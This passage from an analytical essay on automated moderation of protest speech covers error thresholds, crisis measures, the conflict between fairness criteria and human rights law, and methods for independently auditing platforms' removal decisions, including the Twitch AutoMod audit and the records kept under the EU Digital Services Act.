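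Those criteria would need to change for protest speech. Requiring residence in Iran or Myanmar would exclude exiles and could endanger participants. The study's annotators were all between 20 and 31, and three young people can't represent a country in political conflict. A panel for protest slogans should include supporters and opponents of the government, people from the capital and the provinces, and members of any group the posts might threaten. It should judge separately whether a post breaks the platform's rule and whether human rights law would allow its removal. If all four of Facebook's Burmese reviewers had been asked whether human rights law allowed removing the tax post, they might have noticed the problem with their default.

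Even the members of a well-chosen panel will disagree. Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether a phrase comes from a song, and more information can settle them. Others are about values. If informed people who have read the published rule cannot agree that a post breaks it, the person who posted it could hardly have known either. The requirement of clear rules then favours leaving the post up, at least where no serious violence is expected.

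When a platform decides what a coded term means, it should give particular weight to evidence from the people the term refers to. It should not settle the question by a simple vote, because the majority may fail to recognise a threat that its target understands at once. Many Burmese speakers, for example, might miss a coded insult against the Rohingya.

Taking a majority vote also discards information that the system could use. Developers can instead train a model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, this brought the smaller Arabic models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but took them further away on unanimous ones. Jury learning models each annotator separately, so the platform has to choose explicitly whose views make up the verdict.

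Software also needs to identify comments that people would disagree about. Yadav found that the commercial model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the most disputed comments. It worked much better to ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measure how uncertain the answers were. This method scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. On hate speech from another platform, the score fell to 0.52, so a company would have to test the method on its own posts in each language.

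Human review prevents the most harm when a post's score is close to the threshold for removal, and those posts are not always the disputed ones. In Yadav's main example, a missed violation is five times as harmful as a wrongful removal, which puts the threshold at 17 per cent. Reviewers would therefore prevent the most harm by checking posts with scores near 17 per cent, but annotators disagree most about posts near 50 per cent. A platform that wants both to reduce harm and to have people decide contested political questions needs two separate criteria for sending posts to reviewers.

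### Starting and ending crisis measures

Meta developed its Crisis Policy Protocol after the Oversight Board's decision on Donald Trump's suspension. In the hostage case, the Board could not tell whether the exception for condemning the kidnappings came from this protocol or whether staff had improvised it. It also could not tell when the exception would end.

A better protocol would publish its triggers, such as a coup, a nationwide internet shutdown, or killings at a protest. A government's declaration of an emergency should not be enough on its own, since the government may have declared it to stop the protest. When a trigger occurs, the platform should first bring in reviewers, event notes and a team to measure errors. BSR recommended that Meta systematically track both wrongful removals and missed violations during a crisis. The platform would lower thresholds later, one rule at a time,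 and only if those measurements supported the change.

Every stricter measure should lapse after a set period, perhaps 14 days, unless the company publishes a reason for renewing it. The right length is a guess, and a long war would need many renewals. Exceptions that protect speech should instead end on a date the company announces in advance, and it should leave earlier posts alone. If Meta suddenly stopped allowing an Iranian slogan, people who had relied on the exception could receive strikes for old posts.

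The Board accepted that Meta may introduce an exception in stages to test it. Starting with a random selection of users, instead of the accounts in cross-check, would provide a similar test without favouring prominent people. A random selection would still treat some users worse through no fault of their own, so the test should be short.

### Two kinds of equality that conflict

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated in two languages, A and B, and scores every post either 0.9 or 0.1. The platform removes posts that score 0.9. People publish 1,000 posts in each language, but violations are more common in language B.

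| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a score of 0.9 | 100 | 500 |
| Posts with a score of 0.1 | 900 | 500 |
| Permitted posts removed | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Violations missed | 90 of 180 (50%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

A given score corresponds to the same probability of a violation in both languages, and nine in ten removals are correct in each. But a permitted post is about eight times as likely to be removed in language B as in language A, and a violation is five times as likely to be left up in language A as in language B. When violations are more common in one language, a classifier that makes errors generally cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates across the two. Using different thresholds could narrow the gap in one kind of error, but the platform would then treat posts differently even when they were equally likely to be violations.

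Human rights law does not specify which kind of equality a classifier should satisfy. For political speech, the strongest case is for limiting the gap between languages or dialects in the share of permitted posts removed, because a person who has broken no rule should not lose her post over what other speakers of her language write. The platform would also need to limit missed violations, or it could meet the first limit by no longer protecting those speakers from abuse. If a classifier cannot meet both limits in a dialect, it should send posts in that dialect to human reviewers instead of removing them on its own.

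### Can rights have a price?

Many people will object in principle to weighing a wrongful removal against other interests. Douek cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that balancing a right against other interests denies that right. A platform that wrongly removes a journalist's footage has wronged her even if it rarely makes mistakes, and the safety of other people does not compensate her. There is also no common unit for measuring the loss of a video against the burning of a shop. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

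Douek replies that platforms already trade one error for another, and that denying it only hides the choice. Balancing can also give speech very great weight, and looking for the least restrictive measure often leads a platform to label a post instead of removing it. Finally, fixed rules tend to gain exceptions over time and balancing tests tend to become rules, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. These replies show that a platform can't avoid choosing between errors, but they don't make every choice acceptable. That is a good reason to combine the cost rule with fixed limits, such as the ban on removing political posts that are probably lawful.

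Accepting some errors can also become an excuse. In August 2020, Facebook left up a militia's call for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". Users had reported the event 455 times, which Douek notes was 66 per cent of all reports about events that day. A system that fails to act on two-thirds of its event reports is broken, and no choice of threshold explains that failure.

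### Does human rights law fit a company?

States wrote human rights law to bind themselves. Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, supports applying it to platforms but argues that parts of it need reinterpretation. For example, a state may limit speech to protect national security, but a company has no national security to protect. The law also doesn't permit limiting speech for profit, although a platform needs some freedom to remove spam and decide what kind of service it offers.

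Di Stefano (2024) argues in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* that the UN Guiding Principles use human rights treaties as a list of rights businesses should respect, so companies have to interpret those treaties. The differences between a state and a company still matter for the moderator's design. If the General's ministry complains that a post endangers national security, the platform should ask who might get hurt and how, and disregard the complaint if there is no answer.

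A more damaging criticism is that the law leaves the hard cases unresolved. In *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, Dvoskin (2019) gives the example of automated filters that block posts at upload. The European Union's highest court has accepted such filters in some cases, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censorship before publication. Dvoskin argues that Article 19 is compatible with both positions. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, Douek (2021) adds that companies may adopt the vocabulary of human rights because it constrains them so little, and asks whether consulting the law would ever lead a platform's lawyer to choose a different policy.

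Human rights law rules out secret lists and punishments without reasons, but it leaves a range of answers on ambiguous slogans. The Oversight Board's use of the law's three-part test led Meta to change its treatment of *shaheed* and of the Iranian slogan, but Board members applying the same law split over "From the river to the sea". Di Stefano points out that all law develops through interpretation. Sander, another legal scholar, sees human rights as a standard for a platform's procedures and oversight as well as for its rules. The procedural requirements are the easiest to build into software.

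If several answers respect human rights, someone has to choose among them. Dvoskin (2023) warns in *Expert Governance of Online Speech* that the human rights approach gives this power to experts while seeming to give it to the public. For example, an engineer could set how heavily the system weighs wrongly removing a post against wrongly leaving one up, without anyone noticing. Publishing that weighting for each rule would at least let protesters, and the people whom incitement threatens, argue that it is wrong.

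### "Death to the General" in the new system

An ordinary classifier scored the student's clip at 0.88 for incitement. The new system also has the event note, a transcript and the panel's finding that people use the slogan to demand the ruler's resignation. If it puts the chance of a real threat at 1 per cent, and a missed threat counts as a loss of 40 units instead of 5 because a life may be at stake, then leaving the post up has an expected loss of 0.4 units. That is less than the 1 unit assigned to a review, so the post stays up without one.

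Another user posts the slogan with a picture of a rifle, and the system estimates 30 per cent. Half the panel recognises the picture as the cover of a protest album, and the other half sees a threat. The system stops reshares for up to an hour and sends the post to a reviewer who knows the music. The reviewer leaves it up.

A third post gives the route of the General's motorcade, which leaves in twenty minutes. The estimate is 90 per cent, which is low enough that the post would normally be reviewed first, but a review takes half an hour and would finish too late. The system removes the post immediately without giving the account a strike, and a person checks the decision afterwards.

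Then someone tries to kill the General. The event note changes, and the estimate for a post with the slogan alone rises to 3 per cent. Leaving such a post up now has an expected loss of 1.2, so reviewers should read these posts if staffing allows. The slogan remains allowed, and the extra reviews end after 14 days unless the platform renews them.

This design will leave some threats online. If 50,000 people posted the bare slogan before the attack and the estimate of 1 per cent was right, 500 of the posts were real threats and all of them stayed up. Removing every post would have silenced 49,500 people who made no threat, so the cost rule favours leaving the posts up. But the targets of the 500 threats did not agree to bear the risk, and a family in a Rohingya settlement, unlike the General, has no bodyguards.

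A slogan against a minority would therefore carry different risks, so the right decision might also be different. The system would also need a second check on powerful accounts and networks that repeatedly attack the same group, as the Myanmar army's pages did. People would have to do this check, because software that looked only for repetition would also flag the crowd that chants against the General every night.

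## How can an outsider check such a system?

A company could publish the design for a rights-based moderator and then run something quite different. To check, an outsider has to learn which posts the company removed, which it left up, and whether those decisions were right.

An outsider can learn the most from the company's own records. A reviewer with access can compare decisions across languages, follow one post through every step and question the staff who set the thresholds. BSR worked this way and found that Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful removals per user than Hebrew speakers, which nobody could have established without Meta's data. But Meta commissioned the review and supplied the data, and no second team can repeat the analysis. The company's mistakes also remain in its records. If a moderator wrongly marked a chant as a threat, the removal counts as correct until someone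 else reads the post.

### Judging removed posts again

The most direct way to measure wrongful removals is to have independent speakers of the dialect judge a random sample of removed posts. The auditor should mix in some posts that stayed up, so that the speakers can't guess the company's verdict. Similarly, the annotators for *What Majority Labels Hide* never saw the predictions of the AI model that had helped select the comments.

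Suppose that about 10 per cent of removals in a dialect are wrong, which is Meta's own estimate for its removals worldwide. To estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 865 posts.

The calculation uses 1.96 because about 95 per cent of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The required sample size barely depends on how many posts the company removed, so 865 posts are enough for 50,000 removals or for five million. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take four times as many posts.

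Comparing two dialects also takes large samples. If the true rates are 10 and 15 per cent, an auditor needs roughly 685 posts from each dialect for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when none exists. Telling 10 from 12 per cent would take about 3,840 posts from each.

A sample of 865 posts spread over a two-week protest comes to about 62 a day, so each day's estimate of the share of removals that were wrong would be uncertain by more than 7 percentage points either way. An auditor would notice a day when half the removals were wrong, but not a rise from 10 to 15 per cent. An auditor who knows when the company changed a threshold can sample extra posts from the days just before and after.

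Duplicate posts reduce the information in a sample. If 400 of the 865 posts were the same cartoon, removed by one bad entry in a matching bank, the speakers would be judging only 466 different items. The auditor should therefore report both the number of wrongly removed posts and the number of separate mistakes that caused the removals.

The speakers will also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5 per cent of all posts, in either direction, a true wrongful removal rate of 10 per cent will look like 14 per cent, because most removals are correct and so more of them will be misjudged as wrongful than the reverse. A larger sample doesn't fix this. The auditor can roughly estimate the error by repeating some posts and adding others that experts have already judged.

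The company also has to draw the sample honestly. It could automatically set aside every hundredth post as it removes them, before anyone knows which removals will embarrass the company.

### Two verdicts on every post

The speakers should judge whether each post broke the platform's rule and whether human rights law would allow its removal. Suppose they find that 87 of the 865 removed posts broke no rule, and that another 173 broke a rule but are protected by human rights law. The wrongful removal rate is then 10 per cent by the platform's standard and, if the law also protects the 87, 30 per cent by the human rights standard.

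Better software or reviewers might have kept the 87 wrongly removed posts up, but only a change in the rule would protect the 173. An auditor who scored posts against the rule alone would also give a company a better score for making the rule stricter, because some wrongful removals would then count as correct even though no posts were restored.

Judging posts by human rights standards is harder because the verdict depends on context. Human Rights Myanmar points out that a platform may have information about a speaker's identity, influence and past conduct that outside researchers can't see. The auditor therefore needs some of that information, along with a note of what was happening when the post appeared. If reviewers still disagree, the auditor should publish how many reached each verdict.

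### Looking for missed violations

Missed violations are hard to find because they are rare among the posts that stay up. In the invented example of a platform with a million posts a day, the high threshold left 4,000 violations among the 992,020 posts that stayed up. A random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain about four violations.

The auditor can do much better by sampling more heavily from posts with higher scores. Suppose 40,000 of the remaining posts have middling scores and contain 3,000 of the violations, while the other 952,020 have low scores and contain 1,000. A sample of 1,000 from each group would turn up about 75 violations in the first and one in the second. The auditor then scales each result up to the size of its group. The estimate for the low-scoring posts is still imprecise, because even if the sample of 1,000 contained no violations, the whole group could contain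 about 2,850.

An outsider who can't get the company's scores can use another model's. *What Majority Labels Hide* used a small AI model to screen 77,603 YouTube comments. The model predicted that 16.8 per cent were sexist, and the study deliberately raised the share of those comments to 41.9 per cent in its sample. Anyone estimating how common sexism is from such a sample would have to give those comments less weight.

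Both the company's software and the auditor's model may give a coded insult a low score. People from the group it targets are more likely to recognise the insult. Examples they collect can show that a kind of violation gets through, but not how often, because the examples aren't a random sample.

### Sending test posts

Someone without access to the system can write pairs of posts that differ only in language, or only in the group they mention, and see which ones the platform removes. In a hypothetical test of 200 Arabic and Hebrew pairs, the platform might remove both posts in 20 pairs, neither in 140, only the Arabic post in 30, and only the Hebrew post in 10. If it treated the languages alike, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in about two of every thousand tests.

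Writing fair pairs of test posts is difficult because two words with the same dictionary meaning can differ in force. Independent speakers should confirm that the two versions are equally serious before the test. A difference in how the system handles them would then be good evidence of unequal treatment, but it wouldn't show how many real users were affected, since real posts differ from test posts.

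An outsider can test a live system, as the Twitch audit reported in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* did. The researchers surveyed 43 large platforms for one that had an adjustable filter and let them hide their messages from the public. Only Reddit and Twitch qualified, and they chose Twitch. They set up streams that nobody else could see and ran three automated accounts. One sent messages to the chat, and another recorded those that appeared. The third received notices of the messages that Twitch's filter, AutoMod, had blocked, with the reason for each. The researchers used more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets whose comments were already labeled hateful or harmless.

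At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22 per cent of the hateful messages, but only 6 or 7 per cent in two datasets of implied hatred. It also flagged 16 per cent of the harmless messages, ranging from 2 per cent in one dataset to 41 per cent in another that was designed to fool hate speech software. Because the results depend so much on which messages are tested, none of these figures can be used as the error rate for ordinary Twitch chat.

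Smaller tests helped explain the errors. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod flagged all of them. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences that used 20 sensitive phrases to teach or empower, which Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of these sentences at the "some filtering" level and 98.5 per cent at the maximum. The sentences were deliberately hard cases, so the results show a weakness in how the filter handles context, but they don't measure how often it blocks harmless speech in general.

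Live testing was also difficult. Twitch kept banning the automated accounts, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages didn't appear in the chat or produce a notice. The researchers suspected that an earlier, undocumented filter had caught them, so an outsider trying to test one filter may be testing two. All the messages were in English, and the audit did not cover video or protests.

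### Testing during real unrest

Only the researchers saw the hateful test messages on Twitch. If test posts were public during a riot, a fake call to bring weapons to a mosque might draw a crowd, and a fake threat might send the police after an innocent person. Test posts would also take up reviewers' time when they are busiest, and the company might later train its software on them. A local volunteer who posted them could lose an account or be arrested.

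An auditor can test for wrongful removals by having people post lawful slogans and accurate news reports, if those people understand the risk. Auditors should not publish incitement during unrest, but the company could let them run dangerous test posts through an isolated copy of its software, where nobody would see them. This test would leave out user reports and human reviewers.

Outsiders can also report posts that already exist, as Human Rights Myanmar did to test Facebook. The organisation assessed the risks in advance and sent its reports from accounts with no visible link to it. It did not publish the posts or the names of the accounts that posted them, because readers can easily trace even anonymised screenshots.

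The law may not protect testers everywhere. The Twitch researchers broke the platform's terms of service and said that a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, protects such research, but a volunteer in Tehran could not rely on that case.

### Complaints and public records

Collecting users' complaints takes few resources and can reveal errors that no auditor thought to test for, such as the missing appeal buttons that people described to Human Rights Watch. But neither complaints nor appeal success rates can show how common an error is.

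The European Union has a much larger public record because its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion entries from eight platforms, covering the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They found no meaningful change in the number or speed of decisions around the vote, although the platforms had reported taking special measures for it.

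The database may be too vague to show such a change. About 41 per cent of recent entries used a catch-all category for content outside the "scope" of the service, only slightly less than a year earlier. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields, which include the language of the post. The entries also don't contain the posts, so nobody can use them to review the decisions.

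Outsiders can learn more about a surge in moderation when platforms file detailed entries. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn reported a surge of decisions about comments and placed them in a specific category for harm to civic debate or elections. Tessa and colleagues could see that the comments were written about 45 days earlier and that staff made nearly all the decisions manually. For most other peaks, the entries gave too little detail to tell whether they were related to the election.

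Platforms write these entries themselves, and some are implausible. X reported that it made 99 per cent of its decisions manually and with no delay. TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries about content it had supposedly moderated before it was published.

Comparing public records can expose such problems. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared Instagram's transparency reports with the database. For one period, Instagram reported nearly 18 million account terminations, but the database held 12.6 million. For the next, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database held 23.7 million. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but an outsider can't tell which number to use. The same study notes that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 per cent and TikTok an error rate of 1.4 per cent. Because these rates measure different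 things, they don't show that TikTok's software was more accurate.

### What European law adds

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders several other sources of information. Article 15 applies to most online services, but the other articles in this table apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 15 | Public reports on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
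| 34 | A yearly assessment of the risks a service creates, including risks to free expression and civic debate |
| 35 | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 36 | Special measures in a crisis, if the European Commission orders them |
| 37 | A yearly independent audit at the platform's expense |
| 40 | Access to data for regulators and qualified researchers |

The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* argues that the three-part human rights test can help decide whether a measure that restricts speech meets the standard in Article 35.

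The Commission can use Article 36 when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU. It can order a platform to examine whether its service contributes to the threat, take action and report back. The Commission must consider the effects on people's rights, but the article doesn't require the platform to count the lawful posts it removes in response to the order.

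The first audits under Article 37, which sounds closest to the audit that protesters need, mainly checked procedures. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok from late 2024. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure at one moment. These methods suit an accounts department whose controls rarely change. An auditor of a moderation system could confirm in June that staff must approve every new threshold without learning anything about the threshold they approve in October.

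Solarova and colleagues also found that auditors tested the same legal duty inconsistently, and they warn that audit firms may depend financially on the platforms they audit. The researchers recommend simulating users and observing how the software responds. Their study covered recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, so it is only indirect evidence about political speech. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits of 2024–25 and found that 43 per cent gave a negative opinion on how platforms notify people who report illegal content. This finding is relevant to people who report threats, but it is little evidence of how platforms treat a protester whose video has disappeared.

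### What platforms admit about political speech

The yearly risk assessments discuss political speech more directly. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, summarised them in July and reported that automated systems can misread context and remove lawful posts, and that people can abuse reporting tools to get others' posts removed. It quotes Facebook's 2025 assessment, which lists "language/dialect limitations of human reviewers or classifiers" among the risks to free expression. Facebook thus acknowledges the kind of problem BSR suspected in Palestinian Arabic.

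Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) reviewed the risk assessments that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. The platforms listed many measures but gave no starting figures or measurable results, so outsiders could not tell whether the measures worked. According to the review, the previous year's reports had also largely overlooked the over-removal and shadow banning of political content. Liberties and EPD are advocacy networks, and their ratings of each platform involve judgement, but readers can easily check whether a report contains an error rate.

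The European Board for Digital Services writes that platforms must take particular care with lawful political speech, including controversial statements, when they act to protect elections and civic debate. But it expressly declines to assess whether any platform complies. A platform can therefore admit that its software handles dialects poorly and describe its remedies without publishing evidence that errors have fallen.

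### How researchers get data

Article 40 could let researchers measure errors themselves, by two routes. One lets them study data that is already public on a platform, which no longer includes removed posts. A team could collect posts as they appear and check later which are gone. But, as in the Myanmar test, it would not know who had deleted them.

The other route, usable since October 2025, covers data that only the company holds. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, secure storage and a need for the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. A researcher could use this route to request a random sample of removed Arabic posts with their scores.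 The process is unlikely to finish before a protest ends, so the platform would have to preserve the posts until then.

Even access to public data has caused disputes. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to it, according to the American Society of International Law. That December, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X, partly for obstructing such access.

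### The records a protest audit needs

Routine reports give totals for several months, so an auditor reconstructing what happened to speech during two weeks of protest needs more detailed records.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Dated log of changes to thresholds, word lists, matching banks and lists of organisations | Whether people broke the rules more often or the company became stricter |
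| Removals and estimated errors by day and dialect | Short bursts of mistakes in one community |
| Times of posting, removal and restoration | Whether posts came back while they were still useful |
| Strikes and suspensions, including cancelled ones | Who lost the ability to post |
| Demoted posts, hidden comments and blocked hashtags | Restrictions that removal figures leave out |
| Government requests and their outcomes | How much speech officials had removed, and under which rules |
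| Versions of models and their instructions | Whether earlier test results still apply |

The log matters most for interpreting the rest. On the invented platform, moving from the high threshold to the low one raises removals from 7,980 to 38,700 a day, even if people post the same things. An outsider who saw only those totals might conclude that incitement had increased almost fivefold.

The records also need a code that links posts from the same account without revealing its owner, so that the auditor can see whether the errors fell mostly on a few organisers. The company should keep a working copy of each model it uses in a crisis, so that the auditor can still run the disputed posts through it if the company later replaces it.

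### People outside Europe

The European duties protect users in the EU, but most of the protesters in the documented cases live elsewhere. Human Rights Myanmar notes that Facebook publishes its enforcement figures only for the whole world, so nobody can use them to judge its performance in Myanmar. The organisation found only one public independent assessment of those figures, from 2021. Telegram disclosed even less. It didn't reveal whether anyone had reviewed a report, so Human Rights Myanmar could not repeat its Facebook test there.

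European data may help people elsewhere a little. If Meta uses the same Persian classifier in Berlin and Tehran, a sample from Berlin could reveal a slogan that the software misreads in both cities. The error rates could still differ, because exiles write about different things than people in Iran do and Meta sometimes sets thresholds by location.

Giving every government the access that European regulators have would endanger protesters. It would be safer to give the data to independent researchers abroad, whom the company and local rights groups would choose together. But unless a law required the arrangement, the company could end it as soon as the results became embarrassing.

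### Privacy, evasion and cost

Companies have good reason to be careful with removed posts, which may show protesters' faces or the bodies of their relatives. An auditor can reduce the risk by having approved speakers read the posts on secure computers, with names hidden and copying disabled, but a speaker of a small dialect may still recognise a neighbour's voice. The auditor may have to leave out the most sensitive posts and report how many were omitted. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures, such as a daily error rate for Palestinian Arabic, because they don't identify anyone.

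Disclosure can also help people evade the filters. In the Twitch audit, small changes to the spelling or punctuation of offensive phrases cut the share that AutoMod caught from 100 per cent to as little as 4 per cent. The researchers told Twitch about their findings before publishing, and said that determined users already knew these tricks. A company could give the auditor its exact thresholds immediately and publish them after the crisis. Until then, it could tell the public the date of each change and the place and rule affected, which would be of little use to a spammer.

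A company can also try to influence the result by moderating more carefully while the auditor is watching. The auditor can make this harder by picking days at random and telling the company only afterwards which days were audited.

Relabelling posts is costly, but it would add little to what large platforms already spend on audits. Meta (2024) reported that more than 40 staff spent over 20,000 hours supporting its first European audit. If three speakers each spent three minutes on each of 865 posts, they would need about 130 hours, so 20,000 hours would cover some 150 samples of that size. Recruiting the speakers, protecting the data and helping people cope with graphic footage would add to the total. A small platform could begin with 200 posts, enough to estimate a 10 per cent error rate to within about 4 percentage points.
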